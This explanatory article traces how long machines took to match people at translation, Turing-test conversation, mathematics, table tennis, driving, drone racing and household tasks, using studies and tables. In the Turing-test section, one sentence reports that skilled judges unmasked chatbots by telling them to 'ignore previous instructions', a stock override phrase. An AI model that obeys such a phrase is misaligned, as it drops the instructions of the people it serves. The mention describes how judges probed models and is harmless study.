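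From 2014, neural networks replaced these tables. A translation network converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, then produces the translation one word at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the source words that matter most for the next word. The translations were much more fluent, and Google switched to a neural system in 2016.

### Microsoft's claim about Chinese news

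In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers scored human and machine translations of a test set, one sentence at a time. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. Under this definition, a small or insensitive test makes parity easier to reach, because it detects fewer differences.

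Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared the same human and machine translations with a more sensitive test. They showed professional translators the two versions side by side, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles averaging about eight sentences. Four translators also saw the Chinese original and chose the version that expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English and chose the better text. The table leaves out ties.

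| Question | Shown | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is closer in meaning? | Sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Which is closer in meaning? | Whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Which is better English? | Sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 99 | 44 |

When judging meaning, the translators had no significant preference between the human and machine versions of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result, but they preferred the human versions of whole articles. Professionals judged both, so replacing the crowd workers cannot explain the difference.

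The machine translated each sentence separately, and some of its mistakes could be seen only by comparing sentences. One article described an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one sentence may accept the name in it, but someone who reads the whole article will notice that the name keeps changing. A whole article is also more likely than a single sentence to contain a mistake. If one sentence in ten contains a noticeable mistake, an eight-sentence article has a 57% chance of containing at least one.

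Sentence-by-sentence judging hid only part of the difference, though, because the translators who judged the English preferred the human version even in single sentences. Läubli and colleagues suggest that the other group, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have been more forgiving of literal translations. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers also tend to favour literal machine translations and to mark down human ones that depart from a reference version.

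The eight translators also disagreed with each other a good deal, so the exact margins are uncertain. But they preferred the human translations of articles by enough to show that the 2018 system had matched professionals only at translating isolated sentences, a standard that machines took 64 years to reach.

A date for whole documents is harder to establish. The main annual contest, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), now uses professional translators as judges, and its texts and methods change from year to year. In 2025 the organisers began by releasing a ranking based on automatic scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that such scores may favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic scorer to pick one. They said the official ranking would be based on human evaluation,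 which they considered more reliable.

The organisers titled their 2024 findings "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" (LLM means large language model and MT means machine translation) and their 2025 findings "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". Easy texts had evidently become a poor way to tell the best systems apart. That is a sign of saturation, but it does not show that the systems match professionals on difficult texts. The 2026 findings, which *Pearmut* (2026) lists as forthcoming, will use another new method of human evaluation.

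### From Turing's game to ELIZA

Alan Turing proposed a test of conversation in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and decides which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He assumed a computer with storage for 10^9 binary digits, or about 125 megabytes. Ordinary computers had that much by 2000, but no program came close to holding an open conversation.

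The first well-known conversation program was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. It searched each message for keywords and rearranged the user's words. A rule for "I am", for example, could turn "I am unhappy at work" into "How long have you been unhappy at work?" ELIZA had no information about work or unhappiness, and Weizenbaum did not design it to pass Turing's test.

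The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, ran from 1991 to 2019. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, write that most entries relied on prepared replies and simple rules and could not stay coherent for long. Critics complained that untrained judges made quick decisions and that the contest rewarded tricks. At a separate event in 2014, the program Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025). That was slightly more than the 30% Turing had forecast, but the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for bad English and gaps in its knowledge.

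### The three-party test

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to only one partner. The judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. This format is easier for a machine than Turing's version, because the judge has no human conversation to compare it with.

Jones and Bergen then ran Turing's version, released the results in 2025, and published them as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online workers, each of whom played four rounds as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge chatted with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was the human. The typical game had eight messages.

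Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge and background about the game. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked the persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models.

| Program | Persona | Share of games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
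| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games, which gives a 95% range of about 67% to 78%, too far above 50% for chance alone to explain. LLaMa won 65% of its games with the online workers but only 45% with the students, who could ask each other about their shared campus.

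ELIZA's score suggests that many judges may have been guessing. If some judges could always identify the person and the rest guessed, a 23% success rate would mean that 46% were guessing, even against a program from the 1960s. With the online workers, ELIZA reached 27%, close to the 30% Turing had forecast for 2000. His figure is therefore a low standard when judges are not trying very hard, although guessing alone would not give GPT-4.5 more than 50%.

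### How well does the result hold up?

Rahimov and colleagues object that the chats were short, that participants switched between judging and answering, and that nobody was paid more for judging correctly. They also argue that a perfect imitation should win only half the time, so GPT-4.5's score of 73% points to a flaw in the experiment. A simpler explanation is that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people write, and GPT-4.5 matched that idea better than real people did.

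Rahimov and colleagues built a stricter test, with separate judges and human partners, a quiz on the instructions, and a bonus for both people if the judge was right. When the program had a persona prompt, 22 of 31 judges identified it, compared with 18 of 41 in a two-minute chat with only one partner. But their program was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1/400 as many weights as the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's experiment. The stricter test also changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

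Jones and Bergen tested the objection about time by repeating the experiment with 15-minute games, in which each conversation typically had 22 messages. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Tripling the time therefore helped judges spot ELIZA but not the language models.

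Another objection is that people wrote the persona. Bergen concedes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A Finnish experiment offers some evidence against this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their test to a language model and used the prompt it wrote, adding only a target length for each answer based on the human's reply. They set no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected judges to identify GPT-5.2 because models are trained on less Finnish than English, especially colloquial Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided.

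Many of the Finnish judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human. They cited it in 23 assessments during the games and were right in only two. Still, 36 games are too few to establish a tie. If judges could really identify the model 65% of the time, an experiment of this size would fail to detect this about two times in three. Microsoft's definition of parity has the same weakness.

People are better at telling programs from humans in other kinds of conversation. In group chats, they were right 72% of the time, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), perhaps because the programs' messages were more than three times as long as the humans'. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 73% accuracy for spoken dialogue. Experienced judges may also do better in text conversations. The most accurate judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment typed nonsense or told their partners to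 ignore previous instructions, but most judges made small talk.

Language models can therefore pass for ordinary people in short, private text chats with ordinary judges. This took 59 years, counting from ELIZA in 1966 to the 2025 experiment. Counting from Turing's paper would add 16 years with no notable working program. Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and the judges' reasons support him, because they concerned style and the flow of conversation far more often than knowledge or reasoning.

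### Early proofs by computer

In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote Logic Theorist, usually considered the first program to prove theorems. It worked backwards from a statement to axioms or theorems it already had. For example, it proved "if p implies not-p, then not-p" from the axiom "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". In this logic, "not-p or q" means the same as "p implies q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof. Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics.

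In the address that contained their chess forecast, Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. A reasonable candidate took 39. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether a short set of equations was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" do not matter. The third is

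n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + means "or" and n means "not". The equation is true in ordinary logic, but Robbins wanted to know whether all the other laws of Boolean algebra follow from these three. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved that they do after about eight days of computing. It generated new equations by substituting equal expressions for one another until it reached one that mathematicians already knew would be enough.

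EQP solved a problem that good mathematicians had failed to solve, but only because the whole question could be written as a few equations. Most mathematics uses many more definitions and earlier results, so the number of possible next steps grows far too quickly for this kind of search. EQP also did not choose the question, so it met only half of Simon and Newell's forecast.

### Contest problems

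The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. The solutions are hard to find but use only school-level methods, and the problem setters know that each problem has a reasonably short proof.

In 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language. AlphaProof then proposed steps in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. AlphaProof had trained by attempting millions of problems and learning from the proofs that Lean accepted, much as AlphaZero learned from games it won. Some of the solutions took up to three days.

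A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that it worked entirely in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Some students scored the full 42, so these systems reached gold-medal level but were not superhuman. Machines took 69 years to reach this level counting from Logic Theorist, but only six counting from 2019, when researchers proposed the olympiad as a challenge for AI. The second figure is short for the same reason that ImageNet appears to have taken only five years.

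Programming contests followed a similar path, but faster. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests and submitted no more than ten. It ranked near the middle of the human field in simulated online contests. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models, which were not official contestants, solved all 12 of the contest's problems in the allotted five hours, while the best human team solved 11. This three-year interval excludes the decades researchers had spent trying to make computers write programs before AlphaCode.

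### Research problems with known answers

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses problems much closer to research. Specialists wrote the hardest set, Tier 4, and its problems could take other specialists weeks. Each has a known answer, which is a number or other object that a program can check, so a model does not have to write a proof and can sometimes reach the right answer through a calculation or an unproved guess.

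The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the model of that name, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. Epoch had corrected errors in the benchmark between the two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for most of a 93-point rise in 14 months. OpenAI describes the new score as the limit of what the test can measure.

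OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, which is a reason to be cautious about its models' scores. But this access is unlikely to explain the general rise in scores, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% (36 out of 41) in the same table. Astra's score also does not mean that it can do a mathematician's job, because someone had already found a well-defined question and knew that it had an answer.

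### Open problems

An open problem has no answer key, so mathematicians have to check the proof itself. OpenAI presented two new results with Astra, one on small gaps between prime numbers and one on unusually large gaps. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. The result on large gaps improved part of a bound that had stood for more than 80 years.

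OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians can check them. If correct, they go beyond what people had managed on two well-studied questions. Unlike EQP, Astra is a general-purpose model. But it is unclear from "helped" how much of the work the model did, and a company chooses which successes to announce. Two results are too few to establish a success rate on open problems, and they are weak evidence of whether a model can choose good questions or develop a new theory. After 70 years, machines have therefore still not been shown to match experts in research mathematics as a whole.

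### A method from outside

| Skill | First attempt | Matched people | Years | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1954 | 2018 | 64 | Professional translations of Chinese news, one sentence at a time |
| Conversation | 1966 | 2025 | 59 | Ordinary people in five-minute text chats |
| Contest mathematics | 1956 | 2025 | 69 | Olympiad gold medallists |
| Research mathematics | 1956 | Not yet | At least 70 | Professional mathematicians |

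In all three fields, researchers spent decades building systems for a single skill by writing rules or improving search methods. The later gains came from models trained on text of all kinds. Learning to continue such text gives a model some of the general knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought translation required. For mathematics, developers added training that rewards a model for correct answers that a program can check.

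Conversation and mathematics fit this pattern better than translation does. Microsoft's 2018 system was a specialised translator, and general-purpose models became serious competitors only later. Translation research also influenced those models. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017 and first tested it mainly on translation. The models' basic task is older than the transformer, since the P(e) in IBM's formula was a simple language model.

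## Why do physical skills such as table tennis and driving take so long?

Robots took about 40 years to beat professionals at table tennis, and cars took about as long to drive themselves safely in parts of a few cities. No robot yet does housework as well as an ordinary person. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox.

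In 1979, Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. His explanation for the difficulty was that animals have been evolving to see and move better for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so new that people are still bad at it and therefore think it is hard. Other explanations are that there are few recorded examples of movement to learn from, trials with real machines are slow and expensive, and a rare mistake can kill someone.

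### Ping-pong on a small table

John Billingsley, an engineer at Portsmouth Polytechnic, proposed a table tennis contest for robots in 1983. According to Mülling and Peters in *A computational model of human table tennis for robot application*, the rules called for a table 2 metres long and half a metre wide, a third of the normal width, and the ball had to pass through wire frames at the net and at each end.

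Entrants in a robot table tennis contest met in January 1985 with two bat mechanisms and a vision system, but "nothing really worked", Billingsley (1985) recalled in *Alternative robotics*. The head of a British research programme had already declared such games clearly beyond robots. But Verdon (1988) reported in *Robots take up table tennis* that scientists thought robots might be unbeatable within five years.

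That same year, Russell Andersson of Bell Labs presented the first robot that could play against people. It beat some of them, according to a library catalogue's description of Andersson's *A robot ping-pong player*, but it used Billingsley's small table. *Robotic Table Tennis with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the problem as still "far from solved" at the last contest in 1993.

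### A quarter of a second to see, predict and hit

A table tennis robot has to find the ball, predict its path and move the racket to meet it. Until recently, most robots did this in separate steps. Cameras measured the ball's position several times, and a program used a physics model to predict where the ball would come within reach. The program then worked out the angle and speed the racket needed at that point, and planned how each joint should move to get it there.

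The racket's speed comes from a short formula. If the ball arrives at speed u and should leave at speed w, both measured at right angles to the racket, the racket must move forward at

v = (w − eu) / (1 + e)

where e is the share of its speed that the ball keeps when it bounces off a racket held still. Suppose e is 0.8 and the ball arrives at 10 metres a second. To return it at the same speed, the racket must move at (10 − 8)/1.8, or about 1.1 metres a second. To return it at 20, the racket must move at about 6.7.

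Table tennis is difficult for robots because they have to return the ball accurately in very little time. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that the ball can travel faster than 20 metres a second and is often in the air for less than a quarter of a second between shots. They calculate that an error of 0.003 radians, about a sixth of a degree, can move the landing point by 10 centimetres. Spin makes the ball harder to predict because it bends the ball's path and changes the bounce.

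Early table tennis robots couldn't see fast enough. With a camera taking 60 pictures a second, a ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 33 centimetres between pictures. Even elite human players take about 230 milliseconds to react, during which the same ball would travel 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table. They compensate by anticipating the shot from their opponent's movements and relying on well-practised strokes.

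Newer robots replace most of the separate steps with a neural network that controls the joints directly, but the network needs a huge number of practice shots. Google researchers said in Popular Science's *Google is training robots to interact with humans through ping pong* that training only in the real world is often slow, too expensive and unsafe around people, so developers do most of the training in simulation.

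### From amateurs to professionals

In 2024, Google DeepMind's robot played 29 people of different levels at table tennis and won 13 of the matches (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024, *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*).

| Opponents | Matches the robot won |
|---|---|
| Beginners | 100% |
| Intermediate players | 55% |
| Advanced players | None |

The table tennis robot played at the level of a decent amateur. It couldn't serve, so its opponents served every time. It also had trouble with very fast balls and with underspin, which makes the ball stay low after the bounce.

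Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, plays by almost all the official rules and serves the ball itself. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players, who had played for more than ten years, and lost both matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). Sony then improved Ace, and Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports its results against eight professionals between February and April 2026.

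| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 100% | No |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 0% | No |

Mukai and colleagues count nine professionals, eight of them defeated, probably because Shiomi played on two days. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Ace's results make the guess about women plausible, since Kihara was ranked 26th in the world at the time. The guess about men looks too generous, because Ace lost most of its matches against a man whose best ranking was 99th and all of its matches against one who had never ranked above 296th.

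The professionals were all playing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to find a weakness like the one in the Go program KataGo. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, said in Futurism's *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong* that professionals are still very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses.

Billingsley also objected that Sony had gone at the task "mob-handed, and used sledgehammer techniques", as he told the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*). Ace has nine ordinary cameras around the court, plus three vision systems that measure spin by tracking the ball's logo. It responds in about 20 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time a person needs. Sony limited the arm's speed and reach to roughly those of a skilled athlete, but did not limit Ace's vision or reaction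 time. Extra cameras are still common. At a humanoid robot tournament in August 2026, the robots relied on ten cameras mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning at 2nd World Humanoid* (2026).

Table tennis robots took 39 years from the first machines in 1985 to reach amateur level and 41 to beat ranked professionals, and they have not yet matched the best players. Much of the delay was mechanical. Mukai and colleagues write that no industrial robot on sale is quick enough to compete with professionals, so they designed their own, which swings the racket at up to 22 metres a second and makes a full stroke every 0.8 seconds.

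Simulation saved Sony from having to practise every shot on a real table, but the simulated physics was not always accurate. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so balls that landed on the table in simulation flew past it in reality. The team discovered this only when Ace faced stronger players who hit harder. It then used shots from those matches to improve both the simulator and the training, so Ace could learn part of what it needed only by playing good opponents.

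### Driving, from empty motorways to taxis

In 1987 a van built in Munich by Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at about 96 kilometres an hour. It used cameras and a model of the road's shape that it updated continuously. A Japanese car had followed painted lines ten years earlier, but much more slowly.

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon built ALVINN, a small neural network that turned a camera picture of 30 by 32 pixels into a steering direction. By the early 1990s it could learn to steer along a road from about five minutes of human driving. But a good driver rarely drifts out of the lane, so the recordings contained almost no examples of how to get back into it. Pomerleau made the missing examples by shifting the pictures sideways and correcting the steering to match.

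By 1995 cars could steer themselves for most of a long motorway journey, with a person ready to take over. Removing that person was much harder. The American defence research agency DARPA held three races for vehicles with nobody on board:

| Race | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | Nobody finished; the best vehicle went about 7 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five finished; Stanford's Stanley won |
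| 2007 | 60 miles of mock city streets with traffic | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon's Boss won |

The progress between the first two races took only 19 months. But 13 years passed between the mock city and 2020, when Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area.

### Waymo's crash record

In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's cars with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

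| Crashes | Reduction compared with people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections, with any injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76–98% |
| All types, with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39–99% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92% and those that injured cyclists by 82%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

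The human rates came from police records for the same areas, excluding motorway crashes. The researchers gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drove most, since busy streets have more crashes per mile. They also multiplied the human rate for crashes with any injury by 1/0.68, or about 1.47, because an estimated 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 96% reduction would still be about 94%.

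Waymo's employees made the comparison, but other researchers can check much of the data because US companies must report crashes of self-driving vehicles. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober, careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

A bigger limitation is where the cars were driven. All four cities have mild winters, and the comparison excludes motorways, where Waymo began carrying passengers only in late 2025. The company also maps its streets in detail before it offers rides. The comparison therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the streets where they operate, but it gives no estimate of their safety on a mountain road in winter, which many ordinary drivers can handle.

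Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for advice when a situation is unclear, though the company says the cars still do the driving. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of the cars stopped in the road while their requests for help piled up. A human driver who had to phone for advice when traffic lights failed would not count as fully competent, even with an excellent safety record.

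Deaths are too rare to compare over 56.7 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safer than people. If the death rate per mile is r, the chance of no deaths in m miles is about e^(−rm). Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the chance falls to 5% when

m = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

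A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and longer if anyone died. A chess program can lose a million games in training without hurting anyone.

Self-driving cars began offering a public service without drivers 33 years after Dickmanns' van, and after 38 years they were shown to have fewer injuries than average drivers on selected city streets. They still can't drive everywhere people do.

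### Why drones took only seven years

Drone pilots race small aircraft through gates while watching video from an onboard camera. At an early contest for self-flying drones in 2016, the winner got through only 10 of 26 gates. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had beaten three human champions.

| Opponent | Races | Swift won |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
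| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

If two pilots were equally good, a given one of them would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. Swift's fastest race is better evidence, because it was half a second faster than any human pilot's. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single camera, beat three former champions at an event in Abu Dhabi.

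Swift trained in simulation for about 50 minutes on one powerful desktop computer. The researchers then flew the real drone a few times, measured how its motion and camera readings differed from the simulation, and trained it again with those differences added to the simulation. The drone flew alone through most of the course, so the simulator needed a good model of only one aircraft and some fixed gates.

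The task was also narrow. Swift trained for one course whose gates it knew in advance, and it only had to pass through them in order and finish quickly. The human pilots had a week to practise on the course, but they could have raced on a new one the same day. The worst result of a crash was usually the loss of a drone. The seven-year figure also leaves out earlier research on flying robots, as the figure for Dota 2 leaves out decades of work on self-play.

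### Folding a towel

In 2010 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Pieter Abbeel, had a two-armed robot fold towels it had never seen before. It succeeded in all 50 attempts but took an average of 1,478 seconds, or nearly 25 minutes, per towel. It spent most of that time lifting the towel, turning it and photographing it from different angles to find two corners. Holding the towel by those corners put it in a known shape, which the robot could fold by a fixed procedure.

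Companies now publish videos of robots folding laundry far more quickly, but they choose the clips and the conditions. Results scored by outsiders have been less impressive. In 2025 Stanford researchers ran a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, such as tidying a room or preparing food. They supplied 10,000 examples recorded by people controlling the simulated robot. The winning entry earned 26% of the available points, including credit for partly finished tasks. In a real home, a robot would also have to cope with slippery plates and poor lighting, and it would sometimes break.

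Machines have therefore gone at least 16 years without matching humans at household work, counting only from the work with towels. The task is hard largely because it varies so much. A towel can be crumpled in countless ways, and simulators model soft cloth and cluttered cupboards much less accurately than they model a drone in the air.

### Was Moravec right?

Moravec's comparison still holds for everyday abilities. Samuel's checkers program could beat him within a few years, while robots are still far from matching an ordinary adult at clearing a kitchen. The comparison holds less well for the time taken to reach expert level. Machines took 41 years to match some professionals at table tennis, compared with 64 years for translating single sentences and 69 for olympiad mathematics.

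How long ago an ability evolved also doesn't explain the differences between physical skills. Drone racing, table tennis, driving and housework all rely on sight and quick control of movement, which are ancient abilities, yet machines took seven years to match human experts at one of these skills, and it is unclear when they will do so at another. Reading a clock is a recent human invention, but general-purpose models did worse at it than at olympiad problems.

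| Skill | How well a simulator can copy it | Cost of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone racing | Very well, for one known course | A broken drone | Champions after 7 years |
| Table tennis | Well, after corrections from real matches | A lost point | Some professionals after 41 years |
| Driving | Cars well, other people's behaviour less well | Possibly a death | Safer than average on selected streets after 38 years |
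| Housework | Poorly for cloth and clutter | Breakage or injury | Unfinished after at least 16 years |

Slow and costly trials explain more of the pattern. Developers of drones and table tennis robots made rapid progress once they could do most of the practice in an accurate simulator. A good simulator also relieves a shortage of data, because it produces as much practice as a developer can afford. Developers of housework robots have neither a good simulator nor as much recorded movement as there is text on the internet.

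The harm from rare failures matters most for driving. Self-driving cars could follow a motorway in 1987 and handle a mock city in 2007, but a taxi service needed them to cope with events that might occur once in a million miles. This can't be the whole explanation, because a missed ball in table tennis does no harm and robots still took four decades. The main obstacles in table tennis were slow cameras and weak arms, which better learning methods alone could not have overcome.

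## How long does a machine take to go from beginner to champion?

Before a machine matches the best human, it goes through a stage in which it is better than some people and worse than others. Chess and Go programs spent decades in this stage, although some writers have expected machines to get through it almost at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, that the range of human intelligence is narrow. In everyday life, he wrote, intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He called the distance between the last two "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because their brains have the same parts.

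In his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander spelled out what the essay, which doesn't mention years, might mean for timing. If Einstein is barely beyond an average person, a machine might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander had once found this convincing, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts had collected evidence that programs usually took decades to go from mediocre to brilliant. He set out to explain the conflict.

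### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts published case studies of six skills between 2018 and 2020.

| Skill | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a program rated about 800 | 2006, a program rated above every human | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner level | 2017, AlphaGo | More than 30 |
| Checkers | About 1956, Samuel's program | 1994, Chinook | About 38, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | 1998, simple programs | 2018, AlphaStar | About 20 |
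| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below specialists | 2016, level with specialists | 20 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | 2012, untrained people | 2015, one trained person | 3 |

The start dates are mostly guesses. Early Go programs didn't play in tournaments, so AI Impacts relied on estimates from David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, and from a Go wiki. For checkers, AI Impacts used a 1956 television demonstration. Its minimum of 33 years counts from 1961, but its firmest evidence is the 1962 game against Robert Nealey, and counting from that game gives 32 years. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

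The end dates use different standards. AI Impacts labels the checkers and StarCraft results "superhuman", but Chinook only drew with Tinsley, and AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit.

The evidence for Go is better. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. AI Impacts reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half of its games against him. This follows from the Elo formula, but KataGo's losses to a weak attacker show that results against one opponent don't always predict results against another.

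Johnson (2018) gives a figure of "around ten years" for diabetic eye disease in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, but the dates on the page are 20 years apart, so the figure needs correcting. The table below applies Johnson's accuracy figures to 1,000 imaginary patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average eye specialist | 18 | 45 |
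| Program, 1996 | 12 | About 150 |
| Google's program, 2016 | 2 or 3 | 59 |

The 1996 program already missed fewer cases than the average specialist, though it raised more than three times as many false alarms. These 20 years therefore cover only the top of the human range. Whether machines have matched experts is also less settled than the end date suggests. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

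AI Impacts notes in *The range of human intelligence* that most of its examples are board games and that, without knowing why people differ, "we cannot conclude much at all about the likely pace of progress in AI." *AI Performance on Human Tasks* largely gave up comparing machines with beginners and average people, partly because some programs had been tested only against experts.

The choice of skills may also make slow progress look typical. A Slate Star Codex reader commented that people arrange contests with machines only where both sides have a chance. Nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets, for example.

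### Why chess comes out at 49 years

AI Impacts counts 49 years from beginner to champion in chess, ending in 2006, when a machine's rating first passed the best human's. Ending the count at Deep Blue's win in 1997 would give 40 years. The 2006 program, Rybka, was rated 2902, which is also higher than the 2882 Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

That standard may give too late a date. The Swedish list that rated Rybka never included Deep Blue, so a machine could have passed the best human rating before 2006 without appearing on it. The starting point is also uncertain, because the 800 rating comes from an unsourced chart by Hans Moravec. Another chart puts a machine above 1000 around 1950, but no complete chess program existed then.

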